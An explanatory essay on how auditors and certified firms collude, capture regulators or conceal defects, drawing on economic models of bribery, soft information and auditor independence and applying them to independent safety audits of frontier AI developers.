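# Collusion and concealment between auditors and the firms they certify, and what they mean for AI safety certification

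## What a safety certificate is meant to tell, and who can hide what

A safety certificate is a statement by an outside examiner that a product, or the firm that makes it, meets a stated safety standard. Buyers, insurers, courts and regulators rely on certificates because they cannot take apart an aircraft engine or test a factory's emissions themselves. The practice goes back to the steam age. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion that killed one person at a brewery in 1865, after which more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. A certificate is useful only if the examiner would have refused it to an unsafe product. Many things can prevent that refusal, including a bribe or a firm's decision to hide a defect from all outsiders.

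### The firm, the auditor and the oversight body

Certification involves three parties. The firm makes the product and knows most about it. In AI, this is the developer that builds the model. The auditor, which AI organisations mostly call an evaluator, examines the firm and reports on it. The oversight body is whoever relies on the report, whether a regulator, a court, an agency or the public.

Economists have studied this structure since the 1980s under other names. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a "principal" who wants something done, an "agent" who does it, and a "supervisor" whose main job is to learn what the principal cannot see about the agent. His examples include a foreman who watches a worker for a manager and an auditor who examines a takeover target. The principal needs the supervisor because the supervisor knows more, but that knowledge also lets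 the supervisor cover for the agent. Tirole therefore separates the rewards everyone can see from "hidden transfers" between supervisor and agent, which he expects to be mostly non-monetary.

In Tirole's basic set-up the principal hires the supervisor, but in many regulated markets the firms choose and pay the private auditors who examine them (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement at the leading AI companies. The firm then pays the auditor, but the auditor owes an honest report to the regulator or the public, who are harmed by a false certificate and may have no contract with the auditor. A firm that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor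 the next year.

An auditor described as "independent" may still be chosen and paid by the firm it audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits of AI, says that the audited party should ideally neither select nor directly pay its auditor. It also points out that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, counted auditors as independent even if the platform chose and paid them, and that a New York City proposal on automated hiring tools required an independent auditor without making clear who would select or vet one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three groups of auditors: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders who are independent of the developer, such as public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, and academics.

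They also split an audit into three steps that different parties may carry out: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. A defect can escape notice at any step, because someone can design a test that would never find it, fail to collect a sample that would reveal it, or judge a bad result too leniently.

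### Evaluation, audit and certificate

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and AI researchers have only recently begun to define them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Typically, evaluators put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An audit is broader and more formal. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

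An audit may end in a certificate, which reduces everything the auditor found to something close to a yes and so loses much of the detail. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to a particular version of a system, with particular uses and conditions, and never to a developer or brand in general. Accountants also describe an expectations gap, which Brundage and colleagues define as the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job auditors have. A reader wants to know whether the product is safe, but the auditor has said that it meets a standard, and a product can meet a poor standard and still be unsafe.

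### Hard and soft information

What an auditor can hide or forge depends on the kind of evidence it holds. Hard information is evidence that its holder can hide but cannot forge. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, describes it as "verifiable but hideable", and Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, uses the term in the same way. A film of a fuel tank bursting in a crash test is close to hard information. Its holder can show it to prove that the tank burst, or hide it and claim to have found nothing, but only a skilled faker could produce such a film if the tank had held.

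Soft information is a judgement that others cannot verify and that its holder can change freely. "Management takes safety seriously" is soft, and many numbers are too, though less obviously. Baliga cites Dalton's 1959 study of an industrial plant, where the liquid in a series of vats was about three times its intended strength, around ten degrees too hot, and flowing at twice the expected rate. The chemists who sampled it daily reported that every point met the laboratory ideal. Their figures looked like measurements, and would have been hard information if an outsider had been able to repeat them.

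An auditor with hard information can mislead only by withholding it, so the oversight body should worry about what is missing from the file. If the information is soft, the auditor can deliberately misreport in either direction. Simply paying auditors for each defect they find is then no longer a safe remedy, because they can report defects that do not exist.

### Why a defect stays out of the report

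Suppose a company makes gas heaters with a valve that sometimes sticks in cold weather and lets carbon monoxide into the room. An inspector certifies the heaters anyway. This could happen in several different ways.

Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, between auditor and firm to keep information from the oversight body. For example, the inspector finds the sticking valve, the company offers the inspector a three-year contract to train its staff, and the inspector leaves the valve out of the report. The training contract is the side deal that supports the collusion. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misrepresent what the supervisor found from an agreement, made beforehand, that the supervisor will not look. An inspector who takes the contract and skips the cold-weather test is engaged in the second kind,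 which is probably harder to prove because there is no suppressed finding to uncover.

A company can influence an inspector without offering anything. For example, an inspector who gets 40% of their income from the company might see the valve stick in two trials out of twenty and decide that a badly fitted hose must have caused both failures. Koivula and Tlaie list sources of such pressure on AI assessors, including reliance on regular contracts from one company, shares in it, and the prospect of a job there. They argue that any one of these can wear down scrutiny without outright fraud.

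Capture is a lasting condition in which an overseer regularly serves the interests of those it oversees. For example, the agency that licenses heater inspectors might recruit from the heater companies, hear mostly from them, and over ten years drop the cold-weather test and then each proposal to restore it. Some papers also use "capture" to mean bribing a single certifier, so readers have to check which sense each paper uses.

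Concealment occurs when a firm withholds information from its auditor. For example, a heater company's engineers may know that a valve is unsafe and send the inspector heaters from a batch with a better one. The inspector may then work carefully and still certify a dangerous product. An auditor can also help a firm conceal information, for instance by never asking how it picked the samples.

An inspector can also miss a fault through honest error. If the valve sticks in one heater out of 200, an inspector who tests twenty heaters chosen at random will see no failure about nine times in ten. Another inspector may miss it through incompetence, because he trained on electric heaters, owns no cold chamber and does not know that valves stick. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists such lack of knowledge or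 capacity separately from conflicts of interest in choosing the auditor and from findings that auditors do not disclose or are not allowed to disclose.

The oversight body receives the same certificate in all of these cases, but the remedies are very different. Training cures incompetence but does not prevent a side deal. Changing who pays the inspector does not stop the company from sending the better batch for inspection. The science of AI testing is also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative about behaviour outside the test settings. An auditor who buried a finding could therefore plausibly claim to have missed it.

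### How far a certificate should move a reader's belief

The credibility of a certificate is how much it should raise a well-informed reader's belief that the product is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. Let 80% of products be safe, and let an honest auditor pass 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. (Take the standard, for now, as a fair stand-in for safety.) Of 1,000 products, 800 are safe and 760 of those get a certificate; 200 are unsafe and 20 of those get one. That makes 780 certificates, of which 760 belong to safe products:

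760 / (760 + 20) ≈ 97%

With the certificate, the reader's belief that the product is safe has risen from 80% to about 97%. In the next case, some auditors pass every product, for whatever reason, and products are assigned to auditors at random.

| Share of auditors who pass everything | Safe products with a certificate | Unsafe products with a certificate | Chance that a product with a certificate is safe |
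|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| One in ten | 764 | 38 | 95% |
| Half | 780 | 110 | 88% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

In the bottom row, the reader's belief that a certified product is safe is 80%, the same as before any audit, so the certificate carries no information. The half-and-half market is more misleading because the fall from 97% to 88% looks small, even though the chance that a certified product is unsafe rises from under 3% to over 12%.

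The reader cannot see which kind of auditor issued a certificate. If the reader could, an honest auditor's certificate would still support a 97% belief that the product is safe, and a lenient auditor's would not raise the reader's belief at all. Because the reader cannot tell them apart, both support a belief of 88%, so lenient auditors reduce trust in honest auditors and in the makers of safe products. The reader also cannot infer dishonesty from this figure, since it would be about the same if every auditor were honest but so unskilled that half of the unsafe products got through. By contrast, a refusal means that the product is unsafe with a probability of about 82%, however many lenient auditors there are, as long as only honest auditors refuse.

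That holds only while firms take the auditor they get. If a firm can keep taking a refused product to other auditors, one auditor who passes everything is enough to bring the whole market down to the bottom row. Something similar happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recounts how banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and took a package to a more compliant agency when an analyst thought it didn't deserve the top grade. Kalkar and colleagues note that investors kept relying on the ratings. Investors trusted them roughly as much as the top row of the table would justify, although the market had fallen well below that row.

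### Equilibrium and the discount factor

Whether a market stays in one row of that table depends on what each party expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour, not necessarily a desirable one, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Driving on the right and driving on the left are both equilibria. Suppose that every auditor passes everything and firms expect this. A single auditor who starts to refuse certificates loses clients and barely changes what readers believe, so the lenient pattern persists even if most participants would prefer an honest market. In the version of equilibrium that Baliga uses, beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, so readers in a half-lenient market would believe 88% and could not go on believing 97%.

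Many of these calculations depend on patience, because an auditor who takes a bribe gains money now but risks later income that depends on its reputation. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on next period's income relative to this period's. At a yearly factor of 0.9, $100 due next year is worth $90 today, and $100 due the year after is worth $81. A client who will pay $100 every year forever, starting next year, is worth 100 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $900 today. At a factor of 0.5, the same client is worth $100. If taking a $500 bribe were certain to lose the auditor that client, an auditor with a factor of 0.9 would refuse the bribe and one with a factor of 0.5 would take it.

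### Why the question has reached AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, are starting to be audited, but they still choose and pay their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company links these agreements partly to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of September 2026 between the US president and leading AI companies.

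## Bribing the auditor to suppress a finding

A firm that fails an inspection may find it cheaper to pay the inspector than to fix the product. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) count a payment to a law enforcer as bribery if it is accepted in return for not reporting a violation or for reducing the penalty. Their examples include a building inspector who ignores a code violation and a detective who conceals evidence of a felony. The standard economic analysis of such bargains is Tirole's (1986) three-party model, whose principal, supervisor and agent correspond to the oversight body, the auditor and the firm.

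### Tirole's model

Tirole illustrates the problem with a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who checks a sample and reports to the employer. The employer has to pay before she can see the true quality. If she can see every payment between the two, she can give the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves him no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the report is bad. This stops working once the worker can pay the engineer secretly. The worker loses money for each faulty part in the report, and it costs the engineer nothing to leave one out, so even a small bribe benefits them both. An engineer in this example can always understate the number of faulty parts, and Tirole concludes that the employer "would not even hire one".

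In the full model, which Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, the supervisor has better evidence. The agent learns whether conditions are good or bad and then chooses how hard to work. The principal sees only the revenue, which is the sum of conditions and effort. Suppose good conditions contribute 60 and bad ones 40. To bring in 100, the agent needs 60 units of effort in bad conditions but only 40 in good ones, so an agent in good conditions is tempted to claim they are bad and work less. To prevent this, the principal pays a bonus for high revenue, and the agent earns more than the job would otherwise have to pay. Economists call the excess an information rent, because the agent gets it only by knowing something the principal does not.

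The supervisor then investigates the conditions and finds either proof of what they are or nothing, and the agent knows which. If the principal sees proof that conditions are good, it no longer has to pay the rent. The agent would therefore pay the supervisor up to the whole rent to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse. Tirole assumes that the two can secretly make a binding agreement and transfer money without loss, so they act as a single party with pooled money.

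The principal responds by paying the supervisor for proof of good conditions. Proof of bad conditions needs no reward because it helps the agent, who would never pay to suppress it. The principal also reduces the agent's bonus and accepts less effort in return, so the agent has less to gain from bribing the supervisor. In a safety audit, the firm would pay to hide a defect, so by the same reasoning the oversight body should reward auditors for reporting defects.

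Rewarding the auditor for evidence makes his income depend on the luck of finding it, and an auditor who dislikes risk will want higher average pay. Mookherjee describes the two extremes. If the auditor does not mind risk, collusion costs the principal nothing, because she can in effect sell him the business, which leaves him no reason to cover for the agent. If the auditor cannot bear any risk, no reward is possible, and the principal has to remove the agent's rent and settle for low effort. Even this auditor is worth having if he costs little, since he will still produce proof of bad conditions, which the agent wants the principal to see. Similarly, an inspector who colludes with a heater company can still supply genuine proof that a valve works, if the proof cannot be forged.

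### How large the reward must be

Tirole published a simpler version in 1992, which Baliga restates. Nobody in it minds risk, but part of every bribe goes to waste. Let L be what disclosure would cost the firm, and let k be the share of a bribe's value that reaches the auditor. The firm will pay at most L for silence, so silence is worth at most k × L to the auditor. The auditor therefore reports the finding if the reward R satisfies

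R ≥ k × L

If the firm would lose 100 from the finding and the auditor keeps half of any bribe, the reward must be at least 50 for the rule to be collusion-proof. With a reward of only 40, the auditor would want a bribe of more than 80, since half of it must exceed 40. The firm gains from any bribe below 100, so a bribe of 90 would leave both better off. With a reward of 50, the firm would have to pay the full 100 and would save nothing.

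Part of a bribe can go to waste because secret money is hard to move and spend, and because favours often cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. A training contract may cost a heater company 100 but be worth only 50 to an inspector who has to spend weeks doing the training. If the company can hand over cash without leaving a trace, nearly all of the bribe's value reaches the inspector, and the reward for reporting the finding has to be close to the company's whole loss from it.

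R is what the auditor earns after a bad report minus what it earns after a clean one. If a bad report also loses the auditor 30 in future fees from an angry client, a bonus of 50 leaves a net reward of only 20, and the bonus has to rise to 80. Where firms choose and pay their auditors, the net reward for a bad report could easily be negative. An expected fine of 20 for burying a finding would reduce the necessary bonus from 50 to 30, and a second auditor could make a fine more likely.

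Baliga's formula also shows whether an auditor who might take bribes is worth hiring. Suppose a buyer values a product at 700, and the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 400 or 500. Without an auditor, the buyer does best to pay 500 every time and gain 200, because an offer of 400 would succeed only half the time and bring an average gain of 150. Suppose an auditor can find proof of a low cost in 60% of the cases where the cost is low. That is 30% of all audits, and proof lowers the price by 100, so an honest auditor saves the buyer 30 on average. An auditor open to bribes needs a reward of 50 each time they find proof, which halves the average saving to 15. If bribes lost no value in the transfer, the reward would have to be 100 and the auditor would save the buyer nothing.

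A safety regulator has more to gain from rewarding the auditor than this buyer does. The buyer gains from a finding exactly what the supplier loses, so a reward equal to the supplier's loss uses up the whole benefit. But a finding that keeps a dangerous heater off the market might cost the company 100 and spare the public harm worth 1,000. The regulator could pay the auditor the full 100 and leave a net benefit of 900.

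### Findings that nobody can verify

The reward of 50 works because the auditor has to show proof. If an unsupported claim were enough, an auditor who had found nothing could claim that the supplier's cost is low and hope to collect the 50. In the example, the auditor finds nothing in 70% of audits. In 20% of all audits, the cost is low but the auditor sees no sign of it, so the supplier would accept the lower price and the auditor would collect the 50. In the other 50%, the cost is high and the supplier would refuse to sell at a loss. Nobody would earn anything in that case, so the auditor would risk nothing by making the claim every time.

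Baliga's remedy is to question the auditor and the supplier separately. If both report a low cost, the supplier receives 400 and the auditor 50. If both report no finding, the supplier receives 500 and the auditor nothing. If they disagree, neither receives anything. An auditor who invents a finding now gains nothing, because the supplier will not confirm it. If the two agree to hide a real finding, the supplier gains 100, but compensating the auditor for the lost 50 takes a bribe of 100. Baliga proves that the buyer pays no more on average than with hard information.

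The remedy requires the supplier to know exactly what the auditor saw, which is a demanding assumption if the finding is a matter of judgement. Honest reporting is also only one of the equilibria. If the supplier always denies that there was a finding, the auditor earns nothing whether or not it reports one, and both can stay silent year after year without any bribe.

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a supervisor who sees a sign of the agent's cost but not the cost itself, so he does not know how much his silence is worth to the agent. The paper does not assume that a fixed share of each bribe is lost, but the supervisor's uncertainty can still make bribery fail. Suppose silence is worth 100 to half of all heater companies and 20 to the rest, and an inspector can make only one demand. A demand for 20 always succeeds,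 while a demand for 100 succeeds half the time and brings in 50 on average, so the inspector asks for 100. Half of the bargains then fail, even though a smaller bribe would have benefited both sides, and the oversight body hears the truth more often.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conclude that soft information is useful whenever the supervisor remains partly ignorant of the agent's cost. If the supervisor knows the cost exactly, the two collude perfectly and the supervisor's reports become useless. A supervisor who knows nothing is also useless, so the best level of accuracy lies in between. This complicates the case for expert auditors, because an auditor who understands the firm's finances can also judge how much its silence is worth to the firm.

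The oversight body might also randomise inspectors' incentives so that the firm does not know how large a bribe an inspector would accept, a policy Ortner and Chassang study in *Making corruption harder*. Suppose that half of all inspectors would receive 20 for a bad report and half would receive 50, and only the inspectors know which. With half of each bribe wasted, the firm has to offer slightly over 40 to win over the first half and at least 100 to win over everyone. It will offer slightly over 40, and half of the inspectors will refuse. The average reward is then 35, although half of the bad findings still disappear. Ortner and Chassang find that random incentives can help, but that whether they are the best policy depends on circumstances the oversight body cannot observe.

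### Defects that a firm chooses

In Tirole's model, the agent's hidden advantage comes from luck, but many safety defects result from choices, such as using a cheaper valve or skipping a test. Economists call it moral hazard when one party takes an action that another cannot see. Kessler proved in 2000 that, under moral hazard, collusion does not raise the principal's costs if the supervisor's evidence is hard.

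Suppose a safe valve costs a company 30 more than a bad one, and an inspector detects a bad valve half the time. The oversight body promises the inspector 50 for proof of a bad valve, which rules out a bribe. A company with a bad valve then expects to lose half of 100, or 50, so it prefers to spend 30 on a safe one. The inspector therefore finds no bad valves, and the oversight body never pays the 50. In the supplier example, by contrast, low costs occur by chance whatever the auditor's reward is, so the buyer pays the reward in 30% of audits.

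The working-paper version of *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000) found that collusion is costly only if the supervisor can falsify the evidence. Kessler concluded that the principal does better to monitor what the agent does than to test for an unknown ability or technology. For heaters, this means checking which valve the company bought and whether it ran the cold-weather test. Such checks will not reveal faults that nobody knew about, and the oversight body still has to pay for reports of those.

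The five results differ mainly in what the firm hides, whether the auditor can prove it, and what hinders a bribe.

| Model | What the firm hides | Evidence | Result for the oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, 1986 | Conditions it did not choose | Hard | The auditor is useful, but costs more the more he dislikes risk |
| Tirole, 1992 | Its cost | Hard | The auditor is useful if part of each bribe goes to waste |
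| Baliga | Its cost | Soft, but the firm knows what the auditor saw | The same cost as with hard evidence, if the two reports must match |
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | Its cost | Soft | The auditor is useful if he does not know exactly what silence is worth to the firm |
| Kessler | Its own action | Hard | Collusion adds no cost |

### Threatening an honest firm

A reward for reporting bad news can also tempt an auditor to accuse firms that have done nothing wrong. Extortion here means threatening a false report to get a bribe. Without a reward, the inspector gains nothing by carrying out the threat, and the company may decide he is bluffing. With a reward of 40, he earns 40 from a false report that costs the company 100, so both prefer a bribe of 90, of which he keeps 45. With a reward of 50, he does at least as well by filing the false report. Either way, a company with a safe valve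 loses 90 or 100, about as much as a company with a bad one, so it has no reason to spend 30 on safety.

Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, draw on this contrast between bribery and extortion. A bribe at least makes misconduct more expensive, because the agent has to pay to avoid being caught, whereas extortion takes money from an agent who has worked hard. They credit Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2010) with showing that measures against bribery can conflict with measures against extortion if the supervisor and agent can falsify evidence together but the supervisor cannot do so alone. For example, an inspector might be unable to fake a film of a valve working in the cold alone, but could do so if the company supplied a specially built heater with an ordinary serial number.

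Hard evidence does not rule out extortion completely. If a company needs positive proof of safety to get its certificate, an inspector who holds that proof can threaten to lose it. The oversight body can reduce this risk by letting the company submit its own copy of the evidence.

For purely soft information, Angelucci and Russo find that a supervisor's usefulness depends on when the supervisor and agent can make a deal. If they can make one only after the agent has acted, the supervisor's reports are useless, because the two will always agree on whichever report pays them most. If they can make a deal beforehand, the principal can reward both when a public sign of good work appears later, such as high profits. The supervisor then wants the agent to work hard and promises not to extort money from him, since an agent who expects extortion has little reason to work. Angelucci and Russo therefore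 recommend a monitor who is present from the start over an auditor who arrives when the work is done. For heaters, a comparable sign would be a low accident rate, but it may take years to appear, and the people who needed protection will have been using the heaters in the meantime.

### Paying the auditor not to look

A firm can also bribe an auditor early on not to look for evidence. *Preemptive collusion among corruptible law enforcers* (Samuel, 2009) allows for this by letting the supervisor and agent make a deal before any effort goes into obtaining hard evidence. In the later *Preemptive bribery and incomplete information*, the regulator treats a factory as clean if there is no evidence against it, which makes such a deal attractive to a polluter.

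A reward large enough to prevent a bribe after the inspector finds a defect may be too small to prevent one before the test. Suppose that a cold-weather test takes the inspector time and effort worth 10 and detects a bad valve half the time. The reward for reporting a bad valve is 50, which is enough to prevent a bribe once the inspector has found the defect. An inspector who tests a bad valve earns 25 on average, or 15 after subtracting the time and effort. The company knows that its valve is bad and expects the test to cost it 50. If it offers 40 for skipping the test, it saves 10, and the inspector receives 20 instead of 15.

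To rule out the early bribe as well, testing has to be worth at least as much as the largest bribe the company would offer. That bribe is 50, of which the inspector would keep 25. The reward must therefore cover the inspector's costs too:

R ≥ k × L + (cost of looking / chance of finding the defect) = 50 + 10 / 0.5 = 70

A reward between 50 and 70 may thus change only the timing of the bribe. The necessary reward rises quickly as defects get harder to find. If the test detected only one bad valve in twenty, the reward would have to be 250. But if the oversight body can confirm that the test took place, it can pay the inspector the 10 for the test separately, and a reward of 50 is enough again.

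Early deals help in Angelucci and Russo's model partly because the supervisor gets information without effort and shares in the agent's success. An inspector who has to work for evidence, and who earns nothing extra if the heaters turn out to be safe, has no such reason to encourage good behaviour. An early bribe is also risky for the company, because the offer may reveal that it has something to hide, and the inspector can then raise the price or run the test anyway.

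### Who enforces a side deal

All these calculations assume that both parties keep their word, although no court will enforce a bribe. If the company pays first, the inspector can still report the defect and collect the reward. If the inspector stays silent first, the company can refuse to pay. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call full enforceability a simplification that gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. Angelucci and Russo quote the economist Hideshi Itoh, who admitted in 1993 that the assumption was extreme but said "it also appears extreme to assume that no promise can be honored".

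The state can try to make such promises harder to trust. *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes* (Cooter and Garoupa, 2014) proposes giving amnesty and a bounty to whichever party first secures the other's punishment. If the bounty is larger than the bribe, a bribed official gains more by confessing than by keeping the money. A company that foresees this has good reason not to offer the bribe.

The best reply to the objection that nobody can enforce a bribe is that the parties deal with each other repeatedly. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort 1999) models capture as the result of repeated interaction between a regulatory agency and an interest group, and uses this to explain why side deals lose part of their value. The outcome depends partly on how patient the parties are, as a calculation much cruder than Martimort's model shows. Suppose an inspector finds the same defect every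 year, disclosure would cost the company 100 each time, and the company pays for silence only after the clean report is out. If it ever fails to pay, the inspector will report the defect every year from then on.

At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the company can credibly promise a bribe of up to 90. Refusing to pay would save it 90 now, but from next year it would lose 100 a year instead of 90, and those extra losses of 10 a year are worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 today. At a factor of 0.5, the largest credible bribe is 50. In general it is the discount factor times the loss, so the condition for an honest report becomes

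R ≥ k × discount factor × L

The necessary reward is 45 for a patient company and 25 for an impatient one, compared with 50 if a court could enforce the bribe. It falls to almost nothing if the inspector visits only once and the bribe would be paid afterwards. Assuming perfect enforcement is therefore reasonable when the same people expect to deal with each other for years, but not when a stranger carries out a single inspection. Long relationships also make Cooter and Garoupa's bounty less effective, since an inspector who expects 90 every year may not confess for a single payment of 100.

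Tirole similarly argued in 1985 that long relationships help coalitions hold together, and that this explains why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. But repeated dealings can also keep an auditor honest, because they give the auditor a reputation to lose. Roland Strausz later studied this possibility within the same side-deal framework.

Some firms can make their promises to reward regulators believable by keeping them in public. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with well-paid jobs rather than hidden bribes, because everyone can see whether it has hired such people before. A bribe leaves no public record, so the next regulator has less reason to trust the firm.

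## Influence and capture without a bribe

A client can influence an auditor without a side deal. The auditor only has to know which answer the client would like and expect to benefit from giving it. There may then be no payment to trace or promise to prove, and often nobody has broken a law.

### Future fees from the same client

The accounting economist Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 why an existing client is worth more to an auditor than a new one. An auditor has to learn a company's business in the first year, and a company that changes auditors has to help the new one learn it. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its yearly costs without losing the client. DeAngelo called this surplus a quasi-rent and argued that the fear of losing it makes auditors less independent.

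Suppose auditing a heater company costs 60 a year, plus 40 in the first year to learn the business, and changing auditors costs the company 10 in staff time. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, competition drives the fee to 55 in the first year and 65 in every later year. The company gains nothing by switching, because the 10 it would save on a new auditor's first-year fee equals the cost of changing. The auditor loses 45 in the first year and then earns a surplus of 5 a year, which has a present value of 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 45.

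DeAngelo argued that such cheap first-year bids, known as low-balling, do not themselves weaken audits, though people often blame them. The first-year loss is gone whatever the auditor later reports, so it cannot affect the report. The pressure comes from the future income of 45, which the client can take away by hiring someone else. If an unfavorable report is certain to lose the client, silence is worth 45 to the auditor even if nobody ever mentions it.

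In a second 1981 paper, DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest. Suppose that a suppressed finding has a 10% chance of coming to light, and that every client leaves if it does. An auditor with twenty such clients would then lose 900, so silence costs it 90 on average, twice the 45 that an honest report would cost. An auditor with three clients expects to lose only 13.5 and does better to keep quiet. The break-even point is ten clients. But this treats the audit firm as a single decision-maker, and a partner whose career depends on one big client may not care much about the other nineteen.

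### Consulting beside the audit

Audit firms also sell their clients advice on tax, software and how to structure deals. This gives the firms more income to lose if they displease a client, and auditors may end up checking transactions that their own colleagues designed. The law professor John Coffee pointed out in 2002 that consulting gives the client a quieter way to punish an auditor. A listed American company has to announce a change of auditor, and investors may ask why, but it can cut a consulting contract without an announcement.

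American companies began to disclose these fees in 2001, and the first studies disagreed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no link between consulting fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail. Neither result is conclusive, because companies that buy a lot of consulting may also differ from others in ways that affect their accounts.

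### Jobs at the audited firm

An inspector may hope to work for a company that he inspects. Moves between overseers and the industries they oversee are known as the revolving door. DeChiara and Schwarz showed how a firm can use well-paid jobs to reward lenient regulators, but the prospect of a job can also make an inspector stricter. An inspector who finds a subtle fault in a valve shows the heater company a skill that it might pay for, and the company may want a former inspector to help it pass honestly. Leniency improves his chances of a job only if the company values his goodwill more than his ability and can tell which inspectors went easy on it.

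### Unconscious bias

The psychologist Max Bazerman and the economist George Loewenstein argued, with Kimberly Morgan in 1997 and Don Moore in 2002, that most biased audits involve no decision to mislead. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, and people look harder for reasons to accept a conclusion they want to be true than for reasons to reject it. An auditor who works closely with a client may therefore believe that a lenient report is accurate. Small concessions can also accumulate, because reporting a larger problem the next year would mean admitting that the previous report was wrong.

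In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, although nobody's income depended on the answer. If the same thing happens in real audits, penalties for fraud will do little to prevent it, because the auditors do not think they are committing fraud.

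Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat partly as a test of this theory. Some of the same auditors worked at the same time under the ordinary rules and under rules that rewarded accuracy, and they reported more truthfully under the second. So incentives reduced their bias, if that is what it was. But Gujarat is a poor place to look for unconscious bias, because the reported price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings. This suggests that auditors made up some readings, which they would have known they were doing.

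### Telling these apart from bribery and disagreement

If an auditor is honest and the decisions really are close, about half of them will usually go against the client. The chance of ten in a row favouring the client would be 1 in 1,024. A single lenient decision therefore proves very little. A long run of them shows that something is wrong, but identifying the cause would take more specific evidence.

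| Channel | Evidence against a bribe | Evidence against honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Future fees | Leniency rises with the client's share of the auditor's income, with no payment tied to any finding | The auditor becomes stricter in the last year before a compulsory change of auditor |
| Consulting | The client pays a normal price for real work, and leniency extends to all its difficult questions | The auditor takes a harder line on the same question with clients that buy no advice |
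| Jobs | The inspector is lenient towards several possible employers before any of them makes contact | The same inspector is stricter with firms that never hire inspectors |
| Unconscious bias | The auditor's private notes agree with the lenient report | Auditors judge the same file differently when told that someone else hired them |

Private notes are especially useful because they can rule out unconscious bias, as when an inspector writes to a colleague that a valve is unsafe and then certifies it. They may not show why the inspector certified it.

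### When the oversight body is captured

Firms can also influence the oversight body directly. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) analyses this by applying Tirole's three-party model to Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly. Congress wants to regulate the monopoly and relies on the agency to learn the monopoly's costs. The agency finds either hard evidence of the true costs or nothing. The industry could reward the agency for hiding the evidence with a future job, friendship, or less public criticism.

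As in Tirole's model, the agency's silence is worth the whole rent to the firm, and the size of that rent depends on how Congress pays the firm. Suppose that a utility's costs are 400 in good conditions and 500 in bad ones, before its managers try to save anything. Saving 100 takes effort worth 25, and saving 200 takes effort worth 100. If Congress knows nothing about conditions, it can set a cost target of 300 and pay 100 for the effort, just enough for a utility in bad conditions. A utility in good conditions reaches the same target with effort worth only 25 and keeps the other 75 as rent. It would give up to 75 to stop the agency from showing Congress proof that conditions are good. If half the value of a favour is wasted, Congress has to pay the agency 37.5 for each such proof.

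Like Tirole's principal, Congress can shrink this prize by asking for less. If it sets the target at 400 and pays 25, a utility in good conditions needs no effort to reach it and keeps 25. The reward for the agency falls to 12.5. In return, a utility in bad conditions saves only 100, and Congress spends 425 on it instead of 400. (Congress can still get the full savings out of a utility in good conditions by offering it a separate contract that leaves it the same 25.)

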